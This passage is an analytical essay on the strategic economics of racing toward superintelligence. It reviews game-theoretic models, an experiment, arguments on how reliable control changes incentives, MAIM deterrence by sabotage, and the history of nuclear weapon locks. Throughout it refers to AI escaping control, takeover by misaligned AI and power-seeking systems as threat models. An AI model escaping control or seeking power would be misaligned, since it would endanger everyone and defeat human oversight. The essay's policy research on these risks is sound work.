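Game theorists have also asked when self-interest would lead states to stop racing toward superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing and pausing to make the technology safe. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if the AI escapes control. W is the winner's advantage, and C can be much greater than 1, because losing control may be far worse than losing the race. A paused contest still produces a winner eventually, so the pause resembles very careful development more than a permanent ban.

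Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if the winner raced. This figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, which do not yield it directly. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale.

Depending on C and on how far one state leads, the states find themselves in one of four strategic worlds:

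- **Safe Harmony**: catastrophe is so costly that each state pauses whatever the other does.
- **Preemption**: catastrophe is less costly relative to winning, and a race is the only stable outcome.
- **Trust**: each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- **Subversion**: the leader pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

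The table uses the paper's formulas to show how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. It assumes two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win. The thresholds are multiples of the value of a safe win, and the table also shows how they change if racing becomes 99% safe.

| A state pauses if the cost is at least | Racing has a 15% risk | 1% risk, less speed gained | 1% risk, same speed gained |
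|---|---|---|---|
| when its rival pauses | 1.6 | 3.8 | 38 |
| when its rival races | 8.9 | 4.2 | 171 |

The middle column follows Roussel and colleagues' model, which assumes that a state gains speed in proportion to the precautions it skips, so a race with only a 1% risk is hardly faster than a pause. A catastrophe must then be more severe than before for states to pause together, but a less severe one is enough for a state to pause on its own, because it gives up so little. The right-hand column keeps the original gain in speed, which better describes an alignment method that makes a full-speed race safe. Both severity thresholds then rise about twentyfold.

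Two states that regard losing control as ten times as bad as winning is good are in Safe Harmony at a 15% risk, and both pause. If the risk falls to 1% and racing is as fast as before, they are in Preemption and both race. The chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 1%. The benefits of the technology may outweigh that risk, unless the race also brings the danger of war. States in the Trust world that were already racing would see their risk fall from 15% to 1%.

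Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see a loss of control as very harmful. They cite polls, open letters from experts and the AI safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how governments would weigh a catastrophe against winning the race. A trusted alignment method would tend to make a moratorium less plausible, because it would convince governments that a catastrophe was unlikely, even though one would be just as harmful if it happened.

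### The contest for the prize

Gan's model suggests how much faster labs might go when competing than if they chose their pace together. In its starting scenario, three labs race from automated machine-learning engineering to superhuman science in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set every lab's research effort to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. The rule would drastically cut capability research, from 50% of the labs' computing power to 0.06%.

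Two forces push the labs beyond the pace they would choose together. Each lab is more likely to win a commercial prize if it arrives earlier, and each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the other two labs bear the rest. Removing the contest for the prize first would slow the labs enough to cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab instead first had to count the full hazard from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would close only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger responds more strongly to any reward for speed.

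Gan repeats the calculation for a less dangerous technology, with a 25% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race.

| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Part of the gap that the contest explains, if it goes before the other force | 91% | 69% |
| The same part, if the contest goes last | 39% | 20% |
| Mean of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

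At the lower risk, the common rule prevents 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69, so labs gain less from agreeing to slow down when AI is safer. The contest also matters less, because labs need less incentive to run a smaller risk. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race were below about 12%, the labs in this model would spend more than half of their computing power on research even if arriving early didn't help them win the prize.

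Gan assumed a race speed and then chose the contest's strength so that labs would go that fast despite a 75% risk. The contest's importance therefore depends heavily on the assumed speed. Labs that thought the risk was much lower would race just as fast with a weaker contest, so the model can't show whether real labs race because they want the prize or because they don't believe in the danger.

Restraint is harder to sustain here than in Fudenberg and Koh's model because each lab chooses a fixed research share and cannot later punish a rival for speeding up. If one lab adopts the common rule's pace, the others slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve. By the same logic, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed. Labs would slow to the common rule's pace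 if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard of its research. In practice, open-source releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

### Watching rivals and trusting them

A firm that intends to match its rival's speed has to know that speed, but AI companies often have more capable models in-house than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also study firms whose progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

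The delay that firms can tolerate depends on the danger. In the worked example with g = 0.7 and a hazard of 0.08, pacing can survive a delay of up to about three and a half years. If the hazard falls to 0.065, the limit is about seven months. Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is below 0.06 and survives any delay if it is above 0.09. An alignment method that removed part of the danger could therefore leave pacing possible, but only with much better monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report on unreleased models.

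An earlier model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that firms cannot restart once they stop. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. The hazard comes from developing more powerful technology, so it disappears when both have stopped. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop by the point at which a firm would not want to continue if its rival had stopped. Either firm can stop there knowing that the other will see this and stop too.

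With the same profit formula as before, each firm stops when the hazard reaches α. Suppose α is 0.3 and the hazard after t years of development is 0.05 × exp(0.2t). Both firms stop after about 9 years, by which time the total chance of disaster is 71%. If alignment research halves the hazard at every stage, they continue for about 12 years and the total chance rises to 75%. Developing for longer slightly more than offsets the safety improvement, although the firms gain several years of progress and any disaster tends to come later.

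If a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain. Greater danger makes this equilibrium less likely because it reduces the value of racing more than the value of stopping.

Firms may also doubt that their rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology so dangerous that two rational firms would want to stop immediately, but each fears that the other will never stop. When firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At intermediate trust, rational firms may either stop immediately or race forever. At high trust, two rational firms may still race forever, but this becomes unlikely as trust grows. Faster news about the rival can do harm at intermediate trust, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.

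Firms need more trust in each other as the technology gets safer. In one of the paper's illustrations, where the hazard is 1 a year and news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive, stopping is possible if each firm sees at least a 9% chance that its rival is rational. If the hazard were 0.55 a year, the minimum would be 44% under the paper's formulas.

All of this assumes that stopping removes the danger, but existing powerful AI systems might remain dangerous for as long as anyone has them. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case a firm stops when α is no more than the rate at which further development raises the hazard, divided by the sum of r and the hazard. A severe but constant danger cannot stop the race. It even prolongs the race, because firms that are likely to be destroyed anyway have little left to lose.

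By this rule, solving alignment could strengthen restraint. Suppose α is 0.3, r is 0.05, and existing systems pose a constant hazard of 0.1 from misalignment. Suppose also that the hazard from war is close to zero but rises by 0.03 with each further year of development. The ratio is then 0.03/(0.05 + 0.1) = 0.2, which is less than α, so the firms continue. If alignment research removes the constant hazard, the ratio becomes 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, and the firms stop because they now have more to lose from war.

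### Players who copied their rivals

In these models, competitors respond to the danger and to each other. The online experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some evidence on which matters more. Players in pairs chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that risked a setback in which the winner would lose everything. The main analysis included 338 of the 471 people they recruited. Each game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The prize was 100 units, worth £2. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

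The three levels of risk created very different incentives. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safe development would tie and earn 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe development would each earn an average of 61 units with a maximum risk of 10%, 27 with 60%, and 7 with 90%. Yet players chose unsafe development 64% of the time at the lowest level of risk and 56% of the time at each of the other two. The difference between the lowest level and the other two is statistically significant in simple comparisons, but not in the regressions.

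The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better. The odds of choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. This fits the idea that competitors match each other's moves, which is also how a threat to race can sustain pacing. It does not prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because both were responding to everything that had happened in the game. The experiment also could not test whether shared danger restrains people, because the danger in the game was private.

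The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. After rounds in which both players chose safe development, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was only just significant, and only when the analysis accounted for each player's opening move. After rounds in which a player chose unsafe development and the rival did not, the trend was in the opposite direction. In a simpler regression that ignored these differences, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

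## How reliable obedience raises the value of winning

Formal race models usually treat the value of winning as a fixed number, like the winner's advantage in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Reliable obedience would change that number, because a state gains little from a superintelligence that it cannot direct. For a state that expects to be first, the expected gain from building one is roughly:

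(chance of keeping control × value of a controlled system) − (chance of losing control × harm from losing control).

### Winning with 50% and 95% control

Suppose the leading state values a controlled superintelligence at 100 and a loss of control at −300, relative to a world where nobody builds superintelligence. With a 50% chance of keeping control, building has an expected value of 50 − 150 = −100, so the state does better to hold back. If alignment research raises that chance to 95%, the expected value rises to 95 − 15 = 80. Building becomes the better choice once the chance of keeping control exceeds 75%.

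The same improvement can leave a rival worse off. Suppose the rival counts domination by the leader as a harm of 100. Its expected harm from an attempt by the leader then falls from 150 + 50 = 200 at 50% control to 15 + 95 = 110 at 95%, but the leader is now much more likely to make an attempt. If the rival puts the chance of an attempt at 20% in the first case and 90% in the second, its overall expected harm rises from 40 to 99.

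Some governments might think domination is at least as bad as losing control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The table shows how much harm a rival expects from a single attempt, depending on how bad it thinks domination would be.

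| Harm from domination | Leader has 50% control | Leader has 95% control |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 110 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 400 | 350 | 395 |

Better control also increases the reward for coming first instead of second. A loss of control hurts both states equally, whichever of them causes it, so it cancels out when a state compares winning with losing. The difference between winning and losing is then the chance of control multiplied by the sum of the winner's gain and the loser's harm. If the gain and the harm are both 100, the difference is 0.5 × 200 = 100 at a 50% chance of control and 0.95 × 200 = 190 at 95%, so in a race that is already under way, this improvement in control nearly doubles the reward for winning.

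This assumes both states have the same alignment method. If only the leader has it, and the rival would still have a 50% chance of losing control, the rival expects −100 from winning and −110 from losing. It has almost no reason to race, and its main options are to interfere with the leader's project or to negotiate. If the leader shares the method, winning becomes worth 80 to the rival, which may then race as well.

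### Which reasons not to race would remain

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would let the first state to build it dominate all rivals. They also assume that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would risk war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of democracy in the winning country.

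The danger of war comes from rivals who would rather attack than let the leader finish. They could strike data centres and chip factories, and they might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or small nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this danger:

- Its rivals do not realise what superintelligence could do. In that case they are not racing, and the leader has no need to race either.
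- The leader keeps its project secret, which is unlikely because rivals can observe the huge data centres and their use of energy.
- The rivals think they have a good chance of winning. This requires a very close race, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety work.

Solving alignment would make a close race less dangerous, because the most important safety work would already be done. But it would also give rivals more reason to attack, because the state they fear could use AI to dominate them only if the AI followed its orders.

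Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage and a loss of control tend to occur together. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up or intervene in time, so a decisive lead probably requires a sudden leap in capability. A leap would leave researchers little time to adapt their methods of control, which might fail on much more capable systems. To break this link, an alignment method would have to keep working through the leap. A state with such a method could seek a decisive advantage without much fear of its own AI.

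Rendall and colleagues identify three risks: losing control of AI, being overtaken by a rival, and war. Intent alignment would reduce the first, but it would make being overtaken worse and could give the loser more reason to start a war. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI might not remain aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned systems. They also expect states whose AIs do not seek power to lose influence to states whose AIs do, which could create a risk of catastrophe even if every AI faithfully served its own government.

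Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, which Roussel and colleagues call Trust. In this situation, each state holds back only if it expects the other to. Better control can turn this into a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other state does. The next table uses the original values, with domination as a harm of 100, and gives each state an even chance of winning if both race. Mutual restraint is worth 0. The last column shows the minimum probability a state must assign to the other holding back before it will do the same.

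| Chance of control | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both racing | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −100 | −200 | −150 | 33% |
| 70% | −20 | −160 | −90 | 78% |
| 95% | 80 | −110 | −15 | No amount is enough |

At 50% and 70% reliability, the states are in a trust dilemma, but they need more than twice as much trust at 70%. At 95%, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both race. If they were holding back at 50%, the move to 95% lowers their expected result from 0 to −15. If they were already racing, it improves their expected result from −150 to −15.

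The table leaves out the risk of war. Suppose a state racing alone risks a war before it finishes, and the war would be as bad as a loss of control. At 95% control, a 21% chance of such a war would cancel the expected gain from racing. There could therefore still be a case for cooperation after alignment is solved, but it would depend much more on whether rivals were really willing to attack.

Fear of a rival can be enough to start a race even if a state sees no benefit in winning. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers that outcome as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China can control the system, so it goes ahead. The United States would hold back only if it thought China's chance of building a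 superintelligence was lower than its own chance of losing control of one. Reducing its chance of losing control from 50% to 5% would therefore lower the threshold for going ahead from a 50% chance that China builds one to a 5% chance. Better control makes a state respond to weaker threats.

### Power inside the winning country

A race could also destroy democracy in the country that wins it. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled the superintelligence, perhaps one company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as over foreign states. That would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Today, anyone trying to seize power needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. An intent-aligned AI would try to carry out its operator's orders, including illegal ones. Katzke and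 Futerman therefore want superintelligence to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, which goes beyond intent alignment and sometimes conflicts with it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list five catastrophic risks from AI in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that solving technical alignment would by itself remove only one, a takeover by misaligned AI. People could still misuse aligned AI, start a preventive war, let rapid changes accumulate until society collapsed, or gradually hand power to AI systems that each followed instructions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the philosopher Simon Friederich, among others, on the risk of misuse.

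Friederich argues that intent-aligned AGI is dangerous mainly because of the power it gives its operators. They could use it as a weapon or to establish a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. A dictator might also give the AI more and more authority to deal with enemies, until humans lost control. The danger of misaligned AGI may be greatest during the transition to AGI and largely disappear once people know how to align it. But the danger of misuse lasts as long as aligned AGI exists, because good operators can change their minds or lose their positions to worse ones. A 1% chance of catastrophic abuse each year, for example, would mean a 63% chance over a century.

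Institutions might keep reducing the yearly risk, which could keep the total small. Friederich doubts that they could do this while AGI remained intent-aligned. Laws could restrict who may use AGI and for what purpose, but an AGI that served a political leader would not resist if the leader broke those laws. Other people would have to stop a leader far more powerful than they were. Several operators might keep each other in check, but this could be unstable and increase the danger of war. Friederich tentatively proposes AGI that no individual can direct at will and that is embedded in society and follows its own norms, somewhat as universities do. Such an AGI would be harder to specify than an obedient one, and a mistake in its norms could produce the kind of misalignment that everyone is trying to avoid.

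Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have also studied how a small group might use AI to take power. This danger seems less likely to slow a race than the danger of losing control, because it does not threaten everyone. A president who values democracy may hold back for fear of what a successor would do with the system, but one who wants to stay in office permanently may see that power as part of the prize. An autocrat might worry that a general or a company would control the AI, but could respond by taking personal control of the project instead of stopping it.

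### Deterrence by sabotage

If a controlled superintelligence would threaten other states, they have a reason to stop anyone from building it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrence system based on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. Those rivals would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. If every major state expected this, none would try to build it.

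Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival would threaten sabotage because its survival is in danger whether the leader loses control of the system or keeps it. Alignment would remove only the first danger. Whether this makes sabotage more attractive depends on what the leader would have done without alignment. Suppose sabotage would certainly stop the project but expose the rival to retaliation with an expected harm of 60. In the earlier example, alignment makes the leader more likely to build, which raises the rival's expected harm from the project from 40 to 99, so sabotage becomes worthwhile. If the leader would have built the system anyway, alignment lowers that harm from 200 to 110. Sabotage is then still worthwhile if the expected harm from retaliation is 60, but no longer if it is 150.

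A rival would also have to guess how well the leader's alignment method works. Rendall and colleagues observe that states cannot count AI systems as they count planes or missiles, and that existing tests of AI capabilities are often inaccurate. A rival might hear of an alignment breakthrough, believe the leader was about to gain full control of a superintelligence, and attack a project that was years from success.

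Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival's AI project. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction would see no need to, and cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a large project. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so either would take an enormous risk by bombing the other's data centres over apparently harmless research. However, the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Competition over AI could also make a conflict over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

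Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study but are unsure whether states should pursue it. They expect it could only delay superintelligence, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers train advanced systems without huge data centres, leaving saboteurs with no obvious target. Deterrence could also become less stable as AI companies used AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own security. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked, states could threaten only missile strikes. A mistaken belief that a rival was training a forbidden system at a particular site could then start a nuclear war.

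Deterrence also requires shared beliefs. A state will stop its project only if it expects an attack, and it will expect an attack only if it knows that its rivals consider the project extremely dangerous. A government that has not understood this could start a war by accident. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that an AI race could also lead to nuclear war, and do not say whether deterrence or a race is riskier.

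They also discuss how deterrence might affect alignment. States would train AI systems to prevail over powerful enemies, which could encourage the systems to seek power. However, any delay caused by deterrence would give researchers more time to make AI safe. A reliable alignment method would remove most of the worry about power-seeking, but also one of the main benefits of the delay. Governments could still use the extra time to work out who should control superintelligence.

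### Doubts about a decisive advantage

The argument so far assumes that the winner of the race can dominate the loser. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would let a state dominate a nuclear power. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat these efforts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Its ideas would also have to go through procurement and production before they could change the military balance.

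If Fearon is right, a state that lost the race could still deter an invasion and would have much less to fear from a rival's obedient AI. Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is by hypothesis beyond our present understanding. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is fair, but it does not show that a winner could disarm a nuclear rival, which remains the weakest step in the argument for a decisive advantage.

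Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to expect a smaller prize even without nuclear weapons. They imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A state at level 30 might dominate a state at level 15, but it might be unable to dominate one at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics could limit how quickly an AI helped to manufacture them. A decisive advantage would then require a long lead, and rivals have several ways to shorten it:

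- They can steal the model. In 2025 most AI companies were thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where level 5 means that a company can withstand the highest-priority operations of a capable state.
- They can train their own model on the outputs of the leading one, a technique known as distillation.
- They can catch up more cheaply than the leader can advance, if extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns.
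- They can sabotage the leader's project.

If espionage and imitation reduce both the winner's gain and the loser's harm in the earlier calculation from 100 to 20, building superintelligence at 95% control is worth 19 − 15 = 4 instead of 80. The gap between winning and losing falls from 190 to 38. Reliable control would still make AI more useful, but it would give states much less reason to run serious risks to be first.

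However, espionage does not make a race safe. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma in which the leader's rivals keep up if they can steal its work and may attack if they cannot. Reliable obedience could also make theft more attractive, because a stolen AI that obeyed its operators might be a working weapon, while one that ignored them would be a danger to the thief. Theft could therefore reduce the winner's advantage over other states while giving more governments the means to misuse AI.

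A leader might still get too far ahead for its rivals to catch up if its AI began to improve itself very rapidly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid improvement would make a loss of control more likely, and that no state can hold a decisive advantage through systems it does not control. Solving alignment would weaken this answer because it would remove the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, though humans might still gradually hand over power to obedient systems, or society might break down under the pace of change.

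Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also express their argument as a game. They start from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a state receives 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the 2 to 1 because a race is dangerous, and the 4 to 3 because they doubt that winning would give a decisive advantage. A state then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races. Racing is therefore never the worse choice on these numbers, so their case against it also depends on deterrence or cooperation making the rival less likely to race. If solving alignment raised the reward for racing alone even slightly above 3, the Prisoner's Dilemma would return.

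States act on how large they believe the prize is, and they may overestimate it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a disarming first strike could make governments quicker to use force in a crisis. President Donald Trump expressed high expectations of the prize in September 2026, when he proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet the US government had repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the winner would dominate the world would be unlikely to let its main rival buy the equipment to compete.

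## Nuclear weapon locks and the spread of deployed weapons

The history of nuclear weapons can help test whether better control makes leaders deploy more of a dangerous technology. In the early 1960s the United States decided to put locks on its nuclear weapons in Europe, while the number of weapons there was rising quickly. If the locks made American leaders willing to deploy more weapons there, intent alignment might make leaders willing to deploy more powerful AI.

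### Always and never

Nuclear commanders face two conflicting demands. Their weapons must always work when the proper authority gives the order and never work otherwise. War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with identifying this "always/never" problem. Feaver (2017) gives the example of a government that authorises lower-level commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. An enemy can then no longer prevent retaliation by striking first at the leadership, but more people can fire a weapon without permission, or by mistake in the confusion of battle.

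A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code held by higher authority. The crudest version, from 1962, was a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to detonate. A better version was an electro-mechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until it received a preset number. Some later designs encrypt settings that the weapon needs to detonate properly, so a thief gains little by bypassing the lock.

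With such a lock, a crew can load a bomb onto an aircraft and keep it ready to fly while the bomb remains inert. The effect on readiness depends on who holds the code. If only a distant headquarters has it, a broken telephone line could make the weapon useless in a war. If an officer beside the aircraft has it, the weapon is about as ready as before, but the lock doesn't prevent that officer from misusing it. The lock also gives no protection once the code has been sent out. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the locks as a safeguard for storage and transport, and argues that unauthorised launches become more likely after a first limited nuclear strike.

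### American bombs on allied aircraft

In December 1957, NATO leaders agreed to stockpile American nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. Host governments did little to slow this down. According to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, West Germany and Italy accepted American weapons in the 1950s without asking when or how they might be used.

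American law was a bigger obstacle, because it required the United States to keep possession of the weapons in peacetime. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense for Atomic Energy, 1978) states the rule American forces followed, that nobody should be able to get a weapon without authorisation except by "an act of force". For slower weapons, such as artillery shells, an American custodian could meet this standard by keeping the arming plug until the order to fire arrived. That took too long for weapons that had to be ready within minutes. By early 1960, the alliance's supreme commander had authorised some allied squadrons to keep two aircraft each on 15-minute alert, and the rules allowed a few bombs to be loaded in advance.

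Officials disagreed about whether the United States still possessed a bomb attached to another country's aircraft. The Defense and State Departments said it did. Representative Chet Holifield, of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, agreed that it did while the aircraft was on the ground, but not after takeoff. Senator Clinton Anderson thought that loading the bomb was enough to create joint possession, which would require a change in the law.

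In November and December 1960, members of the committee inspected 15 nuclear sites in eight countries. Holifield told a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that they had concluded American custody was "just a token custody" and that, for practical purposes, the weapons were in the hands of friendly nations. The members worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which allied officers seized the weapons. Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, had its laboratories start work on one.

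The committee sent its report to the new president, John F. Kennedy, in early 1961. His administration was working on both control and deployment from its first months. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*, a catalogue of Kennedy's national security action memoranda, includes two dated 6 April 1961, one on protecting nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use and the other on the deployment of nuclear missiles to Turkey.

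### Kennedy's order and the generals' objections

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands", including those of American forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) reproduces the order with a memo from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who had compared five possible programmes. The smallest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the allied aircraft on alert, and would cost $2.9 million and take until June 1963. Kennedy chose the largest, which also covered aircraft on American carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23 million, and Wiesner expected it to be complete in August 1964.

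Wiesner distinguished four things that a lock might achieve, in rising order of technical difficulty:

- stopping a single deranged person;
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control;
- preventing American or allied troops from using weapons without permission during a crisis or a battle;
- making weapons useless to a group or a foreign power that seized them.

Existing precautions gave some protection against a deranged individual, and Wiesner thought the locks would probably make that protection decisive. The locks would also deter unauthorised use by troops. But someone who captured a weapon might eventually bypass the lock, so full protection against seizure would require a device that destroyed the weapon if anyone tampered with it. Wiesner did not expect the locks to make weapons less reliable, because the equipment was simple. If necessary in a crisis, the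 government could release the codes to American custodians in the field and return to the old arrangements.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and soon to be NATO's supreme commander, was less confident. He told the committee in September 1962 that the locks were useful in some places, but he objected to locking weapons that only Americans could reach. In a nuclear war, he warned, an explosion might destroy a headquarters or cut communications, leaving American troops with weapons that did not work. "We can be disarmed in effect," he said. Committee members had visited a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris, so they had their own reason to take the warning seriously.

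Holifield largely agreed. The committee had wanted locks on weapons that allied forces might seize, but thought Kennedy went too far by including American ships. It also wanted some operating experience before the government put locks on everything. Some of the people who commanded the weapons opposed the locks, and even the locks' original supporters worried that too much control could make the weapons less usable.

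In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the NATO programme in the top category of government projects. The locks spread to other weapons more slowly. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision about the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, until a feasibility report was ready. In November, Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for writing nuclear safety rules and asked for a summary of the procedures for using the locks. The United States later put coded controls on its long-range bombers and land-based missiles, but its missile submarines, which are hard to reach by radio, had no such locks throughout the Cold War.

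### More weapons, before and after the locks

The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe roughly doubled in the years when the locks were introduced. Unredacted's *7,000 Warheads in NATO's Forces* (2015) recounts a September 1966 leak to the *New York Times*, which reported 7,000 warheads, twice as many as five years earlier. That implies about 3,500 in 1961. The figures are approximate, and the Pentagon still refused to release the official yearly totals in 2015.

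On its own, the doubling is poor evidence that locks led to more deployment. The United States was producing nuclear weapons quickly at the time, and its total stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 in 1967. Many of the new weapons would probably have gone to Europe with or without locks.

The weapons meant for allied forces are a better test, because custody was most in doubt there and the order of events is known. About 500 warheads were in place for those forces when Kennedy took office in January 1961. His administration halted nearly all further deliveries for more than a year while it studied custody, control and protection. In April 1962 the Defense Department proposed to send about 1,000 more, and Kennedy agreed. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) summarises the meeting on 1 May at which officials explained the decision to senior members of the committee.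 The new deliveries were 125 warheads for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defence, and would bring the total to about 1,580 by July.

Kennedy made it a condition that the locks receive top priority, starting with the Jupiter missiles. But when Holifield asked about timing, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said the warheads would be deployed before the locks were installed. Installation on the Jupiters could begin late that summer at the earliest. The number of warheads for allied forces was therefore due to triple before any lock was in place.

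Officials at the briefing discussed what would happen if the warheads did not arrive, and none predicted that deployment would stop without locks. Gilpatric said that the United States had sold its allies aircraft and missiles designed for nuclear warheads and now had to supply the warheads, and conceded that this was the wrong order. Soviet forces facing the allies had nuclear weapons, and Gilpatric thought it impossible to ask the Germans to hold part of the front without weapons that their neighbours had. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, feared that Europeans would conclude that America would not defend them, and that the alliance might break up into countries with their own nuclear forces.

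Senator Henry Jackson objected that the deliveries amounted to proliferation and would make it harder to persuade the Soviet Union not to arm its own allies. He wanted allied strike aircraft to carry conventional bombs. Gilpatric and Bundy rejected this for the F-104, which several allies were building together, because of what the United States had already promised. The committee did not ask the administration to delay the deliveries.

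The view that locks permitted more deployment still has some support. The pause shows that doubts about control could hold back weapons, at least for a while, although a new administration might have paused to review its predecessor's policy anyway. The Defense Department justified ending the pause partly by pointing to new measures to protect the weapons. Some of these were much simpler than locks. An inspection in 1962 found that the army was choosing and training its American custodians more carefully and checking their backgrounds and emotional stability. The promise of locks may also have reassured Kennedy or the committee before the hardware existed. Officials hoped that locks would let them talk more openly about bombs on allied alert aircraft, which they preferred not to publicise until American custody was more effective.

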